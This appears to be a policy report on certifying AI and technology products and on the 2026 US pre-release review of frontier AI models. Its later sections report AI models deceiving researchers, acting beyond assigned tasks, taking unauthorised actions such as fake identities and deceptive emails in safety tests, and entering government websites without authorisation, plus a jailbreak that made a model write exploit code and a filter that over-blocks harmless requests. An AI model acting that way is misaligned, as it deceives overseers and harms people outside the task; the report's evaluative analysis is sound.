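ARC-AGI-3 measures problem-solving, but safety tests can have the same weakness. Suppose one AI tutor gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 test conversations and another in one of every 10,000. In a test of 100 conversations, the first tutor would get a perfect score 90% of the time and the second 99% of the time. The certifier would need many thousands of conversations, or more difficult ones, to tell them apart.

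The difference between the two setups should also concern certifiers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup keeps only the notes a model chooses to write, while the adapted one also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment, keeping that reasoning and summarising long histories instead of cutting them off raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT, so the standard test had not measured the product customers received.

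The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings open to every customer but not tools built for the test. This is a sensible rule for a certifier too. Chollet also mentioned a lot of back and forth with OpenAI over how to test its models. A small company may not have the staff to argue its case like this, so a certifier should publish its setup rules and apply them to everyone.

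### Security patches under FIPS 140

US government encryption rules can make a safer product look worse on the list. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use modules (the software or hardware that does the encrypting) that have passed tests against the FIPS 140 standard. The seller hires a laboratory to run the tests, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviews the results. Each certificate covers one version of a module.

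NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, updated December 2026) explains that when a seller repairs a security flaw, the old version keeps its validation, but the repaired version has none until a laboratory tests it. An agency may therefore have to choose between a validated version with a known flaw and a patched version that isn't validated. NIST strongly recommends patching and then validating the new version quickly, but it leaves the decision to each agency.

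NIST has a faster route for repairs to publicly known flaws, which sellers need because the ordinary queue can be long. *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, from sec-certs, a project that tracks security certificates, records an Intel module that spent at least 341 days in the queue, including 250 waiting for review to begin. If a module needed security fixes at random times, averaging two a year, it would have about a 15% chance of needing none in 341 days.

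The queue shrank from 293 modules in early July 2026 (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026) to 181 on 30 November (NIST, *Modules In Process List*), but some entries had been waiting since 2025. NIST's list shows each module's current stage, and often whether the laboratory or NIST has to act next, but not what caused earlier delays.

Small companies can avoid much of this work by building on a module that a specialist has already validated, but they then depend on the specialist's place in the queue. One such supplier, SafeLogic, announced in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Enters CMVP Queue* (2026) that it had submitted a new module on 19 May and expected validation by the end of the year. The module was still in NIST's queue more than six months later.

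Lists of barred products can also hinder updates. After the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new foreign-made drones in December 2025, its rules would have blocked some changes to drones already in use. The FCC issued a temporary waiver so those drones could still receive safety and security updates.

### The military's list of approved drones

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) created the Blue UAS (uncrewed aircraft systems) list in 2020 to help military units buy commercial drones. DIU reviewers took drones apart to check that sensitive components didn't come from China or four other countries, and examined their cybersecurity. Approval covers only the configuration they tested. According to DroneXL's *Blue UAS Cleared List*, if someone installs different firmware or another company's radio, the listing doesn't cover the drone until it is reassessed.

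The programme's leader, Trent Emeneker, admitted in Breaking Defense's *How tactical units are filling their need for ISR* (2024) that drones had usually stayed on the list once added, and that some no longer met users' needs. Approving a software update took about 90 days at DIU and an average of 12 to 18 months across the Defense Department. DIU's director, Beck, told Congress in *Small UAS and Counter-Small UAS* (2025) that drones risked becoming obsolete unless the military updated them within weeks or even days. An unchanged drone can become less useful as enemies get better at jamming it, so slow approval of updates does harm even when the original review was sound.

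DIU tried to approve updates faster and remove old products. UAS Vision's *DIU Announces Two-Tiered System for Blue UAS* reports that automated code scanning let DIU approve updates in 24 to 96 hours. This is encouraging, but the figure comes from DIU's own announcement and doesn't show whether the scans caught dangerous updates.

DIU also made companies compete to keep their drones on the list. In one week in March 2025, it removed eight companies and added three. DroneXL reports that nothing was wrong with the hardware. Wingtra, one of the companies removed, explained in a notice to customers, *March 2025*, that DIU had narrowed its focus to drones for combat. Another company's drone was back within six months. Buyers couldn't tell from a missing name whether DIU had found a fault or changed its priorities. An agency that runs a list could fix this by publishing its reasons for each removal.

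Removal matters beyond the armed forces because grant programmes for police and fire departments increasingly require or prefer listed drones. Getting on the list was also hard. Aviation Today (2025) reported testimony that the latest annual refresh accepted 23 drones and 14 components from 369 submissions. The witness, Mike Ledbetter, worked for a manufacturer that had not made the list, but others agreed that DIU lacked staff. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon shifts control of Blue UAS List to DCMA* (2025), an industry association's chief executive described a very small team with no dedicated funding.

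The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) took over the list in December 2025. Sellers now submit a checklist and hire a recognised assessor (Bennet, 2026, *DCMA Official Highlights Expedited Blue List Onboarding for Unmanned Systems Vendors*). The plan was for the agency to check a sample of sellers. *DCMA conducts interagency Small Unmanned Aerial Systems, Blue List training* (Kaneshiro, 2026) quotes an agency specialist who said that getting on the list could now take days instead of months. The time saved may help small companies more than the assessor's fee hurts them. The agency hasn't published evidence that the quicker reviews are as thorough as the earlier ones.

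### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces a new review even if the seller never reports a change. The cost rises quickly as reviews become more frequent. The table assumes four material changes a year and uses the earlier invented example, in which a review costs each seller $500,000 and each pupil brings in $10 a year.

| Time between full reviews | Average share of the cycle in which the tested version is current | Pupils a seller needs to break even |
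|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12% | 25,000 |
| 1 year | 25% | 50,000 |
| 3 months | 63% | 200,000 |
| 1 month | 85% | 600,000 |

Monthly full reviews would leave the market to a few large companies, and listings would still be outdated 15% of the time. Expiry dates are better for catching changes in use and removing abandoned products than for keeping up with AI updates.

They also depend on officials enforcing them. The FCC's ban on foreign-made drones and components exempts listed ones, and the exemption was due to end in January 2027. In July 2026 the Pentagon determined that listed drones still posed no unacceptable risk, and the FCC (2026) extended the exemption to January 2028. The published determination doesn't describe any new tests of the drones. Officials may have had good reasons for the extension, but letting approvals lapse gets harder as more buyers depend on a list.

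### Retesting after a change

Retesting costs much less if the certifier checks only what an update could have affected. Suppose a full yearly review costs $500,000 and each retest costs $10,000. With four updates a year, a seller would pay $540,000 a year and need 54,000 pupils to break even, roughly a quarter of the number needed if every update required a full review.

The hard part is deciding which changes count and making sure sellers report them. FedRAMP used to make companies ask permission for significant changes. According to FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), this requirement was one of the main reasons companies built separate versions for the government. Since February 2026, companies have been able to notify agencies instead. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* traces the policy to a White House memo calling for updates that don't need advance approval.

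Notification should help small sellers, who can't easily maintain two versions of a product, and it gets security repairs to agencies sooner. But agencies may learn about a change without a chance to test it first, and they rely on the seller to report it. The undisclosed data collection that testers found for Utah's education board is a reason not to rely on sellers' reports alone. A certifier could run its own short test every month to catch unreported changes.

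### Continuous monitoring under FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* sets rules for repeated checks in the 20x pilot. Companies must check their automated systems at least every three or seven days, depending on certification level, and everything else at least every three months. They must treat a failed check as a security weakness. Outside assessors examine whether the checks work and may not rely on screenshots as evidence.

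If a product changes materially four times a year, the results of checks made every three days would describe its current version about 98% of the time. But FedRAMP's checks cover security, not the content of an AI model's responses to users.

The final 2026 rules also require quarterly reports and formal notices of significant changes, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP warns companies that more than 150 other rules apply besides its short list of security indicators. A new company can design its software around the checks from the start, whereas an older one may have to rebuild. FedRAMP (2025) praised one pilot participant, Meridian, for moving quickly with a relatively small compliance engineering team. But this is a single company that FedRAMP selected, and its product was fairly simple.

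AI services with priority had a further advantage in the pilot because FedRAMP could assess them directly, while other providers had to hire an outside firm.

So far these are mostly rules rather than results. FedRAMP will accept new certifications under the old process until June 2027, and existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028. Researchers could use the overlap to compare how quickly companies under each process find and fix security weaknesses, if they account for the possibility that newer companies are more likely to choose 20x.

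Continuous monitoring of an AI tutor could mean a weekly test on fresh conversations. Frequent testing brings false alarms. The tutor from the earlier example with less than a 2% chance of failing a single test would have about a 56% chance of failing at least one weekly test in a year. A certifier that delisted products after a single failure would eventually remove many good ones, and companies with only one product would suffer most. A failed test should instead lead to a larger test within days, with immediate suspension only for a clearly dangerous fault.

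### Approving changes in advance

In 2022, Congress gave the FDA clear authority to approve some changes to a medical device before the company makes them. The company submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

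For example, the maker of a program that reads chest scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the updated program to find at least as many tumours as the old one, with no more false alarms, on scans not used in training. If the update fails this test, the maker can't release it under the plan.

A small company has to pay for this planning before it knows which updates it will need. If the plan works, the company avoids later reviews, which typically take about five months. Companies that update often save the most. It is too early to tell whether devices with these plans are recalled less often. Even if they are, the reason may be that companies able to write a good plan are more careful anyway.

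An AI tutoring company would struggle to predict changes to a model supplied by another company. It could still promise to run specified tests before switching to a new version, and to keep the old version if the new one fails. Many developers let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, but only until the developer retires that version. The tutoring company would then have to find a replacement that passes the tests, or suspend the tutor until it finds one.

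## Government approval and safety competition among leading AI developers

A handful of companies, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, and many other companies build products on them. A tutoring company can refuse to use an unsafe model, but only the model's developer can make the next one safer. If government approval led these developers to compete on safety, schools and hospitals would benefit even when they use products that no list covers.

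Three kinds of behaviour would suggest such competition, though each could have another cause.

| Sign | What would count | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Customers move | Buyers leave a developer after poor safety results and choose one with better results | Buyers leave for a cheaper or more capable model |
| Developers exceed the requirement | A developer adds safeguards nobody demanded and wins customers with them | A developer adds them to avoid lawsuits or government action |
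| Rivals copy safeguards | A developer adopts a safeguard after losing sales to a company that has it | Every developer adopts it because officials asked |

No published study appears to have measured these effects for frontier models. The closest thing to a test came in 2026, when the US government began reviewing some models before their release.

### The June order and two restricted releases

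President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, a developer can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government select those partners together, partly so that organisations such as banks and utilities can strengthen their defences early. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order includes a disclaimer that it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

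On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It had released them on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected security partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

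Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

During the suspension, OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request and on 26 June released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the government had been worried about cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

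### Whether a voluntary review can amount to licensing

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner made the argument at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Although no single step created a licence, a developer that had just seen the government remove Anthropic's models could hardly treat the next request as optional. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", and the company waited for what Axios described as a green light from the administration.

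The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning critic of the administration, but some free-market analysts agree with the think tank. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute also described a "de facto licensing regime", according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

A licensing authority can normally stop anyone from selling without a licence, and Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully create such a power without a statute, so a developer that refused to take part in the review might win in court. But Anthropic got Fable back in 19 days by cooperating, which was probably faster than suing. For the few companies whose models interest the government, the review is likely to work much like a binding requirement as long as they expect trouble if they refuse.

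Government approval gives developers a reason to compete on safety only if the government treats safer models better. The withdrawal of Fable in June is weak evidence that it does. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. If that is right, the government removed Fable but left models on sale that could do the same thing.

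Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials may have had evidence that they didn't share. On the day of the withdrawal, Anthropic complained that it had received no specific reasons. It was also in a legal fight with the Defense Department, which wanted to designate it a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* pointed out that this history made it hard to tell whether safety was the motive. Rivals could reasonably have concluded that good relations with officials mattered as much as good safeguards.

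### What buyers cannot learn from unpublished criteria

Officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews at the end of July and discussed it with leading companies on 4 August. They decided to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models (those that developers don't let others download) with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks. They said it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" capabilities or national security risks.

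Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the framework's text, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It also wanted the names of the trusted partners, the terms companies had received for sharing information on software flaws, and the legal basis for the scheme. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework. The government refused despite a September agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

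A hospital comparing two frontier models can't look up what level of risk the government accepted or how close either model came to it, nor can it tell whether an updated model needs a new review. Tech Policy Press argued that any such approval scheme must detect important changes made after a model's main training, because relatively cheap adjustments can alter what the model can do.

Secrecy also reduces the reward for passing a strict review. Suppose half of all models are safe enough for a hospital. Strict and lenient reviews both pass every safe model, but the strict review passes one in ten unsafe models and the lenient review passes eight in ten. Then 91% of the models that pass the strict review are safe, compared with 56% for the lenient one. A buyer who can't tell which review took place, and thinks either equally likely, would put the chance that a passing model is safe at 69%,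 so a developer that passed the strict review gets much less credit than it has earned.

Officials have good reasons to keep some of the test secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, and a detailed hacking test might help attackers. But officials could hide the questions and still publish the hazards they cover, the pass mark and each model's result. Semafor noted that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars, but suggested that there may be little to hide yet because the methods are so new. If so, buyers should put little weight on approval anyway.

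The review focuses on hacking and leaves out another risk that matters to customers, that a model might go beyond its instructions. Nolan reported that in July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had switched off important safeguards and given the models internet access, so the results don't show how often customers would see such behaviour, but they give buyers reason not to assume that government clearance covers this risk.

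Smaller developers disagree about whether the framework helps or hurts them. Many won't need a review because their models are less advanced, and developers of open models, which anyone can download, appear to be exempt. That saves them time and money. But some open-model developers told Nolan that customers might come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. In *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, TechTarget likewise expected the order to raise questions for business buyers about which vendors to trust. If buyers start asking for approved models, an exempt company could lose sales and have no clear way to apply for approval.

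### Safeguards beyond the requirement

Both leading developers put a lot of work into safeguards in the spring and early summer. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on them in the month before it launched Fable. OpenAI ran high-end chips for more than 700,000 hours in total to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request. Both companies also use separate AI systems to detect and block dangerous answers as their models produce them.

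These protections could be a result of safety competition, but both companies also had reason to expect official scrutiny. Anthropic had been working with the government on its plans since April, when it announced an earlier Mythos model with unusual hacking abilities. OpenAI released its preview two weeks after the withdrawal of Fable, so at least some of its work probably began earlier. Neither company has published evidence that customers chose its model because of the protections.

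The episode did lead rivals to cooperate. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The scale could help officials avoid treating a minor flaw as an emergency, and could help buyers if developers published their scores. However, established companies would be setting the scale, and Leland's theory suggests this warrants scrutiny.

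*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic acknowledged its new filter blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, and that users complained about the stricter safeguards after the model came back. The complaints don't show how many users left, but they fit a basic problem with such safeguards, which mostly protect people other than the user. A programmer gains little from a filter that stops a stranger from hacking a bank, but loses time whenever it blocks an ordinary request. Buyers are more likely to pay for a model that doesn't delete their files or email their clients without permission. Government approval is therefore most useful for safeguards that protect other people, because customers have little reason to reward developers for them.

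### Public reviews without a pass mark

Public reviews can put pressure on developers without deciding which models they may sell. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer didn't intend. In October 2026, METR said its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A simple "approved" label would not have shown whether a model was safe because of its safeguards or because it wasn't yet capable enough to do much damage.

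METR may also have influenced what Anthropic disclosed. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and said the company's August risk report had understated the effect. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for such acceleration. The timing suggests a link, but Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose risks. METR's work also depends on access that Anthropic can refuse. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up.

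The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades developers on matters such as risk assessment, safety plans and openness. Anthropic had the best grade in each of the first three editions, but never scored above C+. Because the index compares companies directly, a buyer can use it without reading hundreds of pages of safety reports.

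Grades can rise for reasons that have little to do with the index. Meta went from an F in December 2024 to a D in July 2025. Between those grades, it published a policy for handling severe risks from its models, the kind of step that earns credit in the index. But Meta had already promised governments that it would publish such a policy at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the first index came out. The institute also changed some of its criteria between editions, so part of the rise may come from those changes.

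There is even less evidence about buyers. Anthropic's sales to businesses grew quickly while it led the index, but that isn't enough to credit the index, because its models were also popular with programmers for the quality of their code. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask companies what information they used to choose a model, or check whether spending shifted soon after new grades were published.

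### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

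OpenAI set the standard itself. It attributed its decision to hold back the model to internal tests, not a government review, and the federal test of hacking ability doesn't measure deception. This makes the case the best recent example of a developer holding back a model without an approved list, but it doesn't necessarily show that OpenAI would do the same if it had a lot to lose.

Political pressure is one alternative explanation. Beaumont reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before the announcement, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Technology executives were due to meet the president the day after the announcement. OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic in June, so it had reason to avoid another incident.

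It could also have been an ordinary decision about quality. Businesses don't want software that lies about its work or uses accounts without permission. A car maker that delays a model because of faulty brakes is protecting its sales as well as its drivers. Competition is most likely to improve safety where safety and quality overlap in this way.

The delay was short. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have appeared. OpenAI lost some sales and some publicity at its annual developer conference, but not its main investment in the model, because it planned to keep using GPT-6.1's base model for later versions.

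Some people suspect such announcements are meant to make a model sound powerful. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thought this unlikely because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. That argument is reasonable, and the timing just before the conference also makes a publicity stunt less plausible. Most likely, the test results were bad, and the developer found it easier to act on them because it was under pressure and had little to lose by waiting.

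Jackson noted that some users responded to OpenAI's decision by promising to switch to Anthropic. Such promises are easy to make, and nobody has shown how many users kept them, but these users were threatening to punish a developer for withholding a model that had failed its safety tests. Customers also couldn't easily compare the cancelled model, GPT-6.1, with GPT-6 Astra, which was still on sale. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI may have had good evidence that GPT-6.1 was even worse, but outsiders couldn't check it.

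### Private verifiers under government supervision

Jackson concluded that governments should decide whether such models are safe enough to release. Others want private organisations to check them, because these organisations can hire specialists and change their tests faster than a government agency can.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments set targets, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators that could meet them. AI developers would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the targets, and could lose their licences if they failed.

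Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch this by checking results, which is easier for common accidents than for rare disasters. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled the problem in *Both Eyes Open* and found that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire, because developers learn to behave well when regulators look closely, so regulators earn little from better tests. They recommended that the government pay regulators unless it discovers that they missed something they should have found.

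California's SB 813, introduced by state senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, proposed voluntary certification for AI developers. In an early version, the state attorney general would approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", and developers could seek certification from any of them. A certified developer would have a defence in court if its AI injured someone or damaged property. Supporters argued that this would give companies a reason to accept outside checks and some certainty about what the law required. Later proposals in other states call such bodies "independent verification organizations".

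Protection from lawsuits makes lenient review more attractive. If every certificate gives the same legal defence, a developer gains nothing in court by choosing the strictest certifier. People injured by a certified product could find it harder to win compensation. The bill would have let the attorney general withdraw approval from an organisation that lost its independence from the industry or failed to follow its own plan, but officials might learn of the problem only after an accident. A large developer could also afford certification more easily than a new one, and would gain more from the legal protection because it faces more potential claims.

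Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. New groups could then start evaluating models without waiting for official permission, and a president couldn't silence a critical evaluator by revoking its licence. If the court requirement had applied to the June withdrawal, officials would have had to present their evidence against Fable to a judge.

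But without licences, nobody decides in advance who is competent to evaluate a frontier model. A developer that chooses its own evaluator could pick a friendly one, and the government would have to prove a catastrophic risk, possibly without having seen a thorough test. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. That might spare small companies from following different rules in each state, but it would replace those laws with rules an established developer helped write. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

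In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests how to make private verifiers less lenient. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. The researchers assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

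The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't separate the effect of random assignment from that of the repeat measurements. Checking a model for deception is also harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, and far fewer people know how to do it. Still, the results support having the government assign evaluators and pay for some repeat tests.
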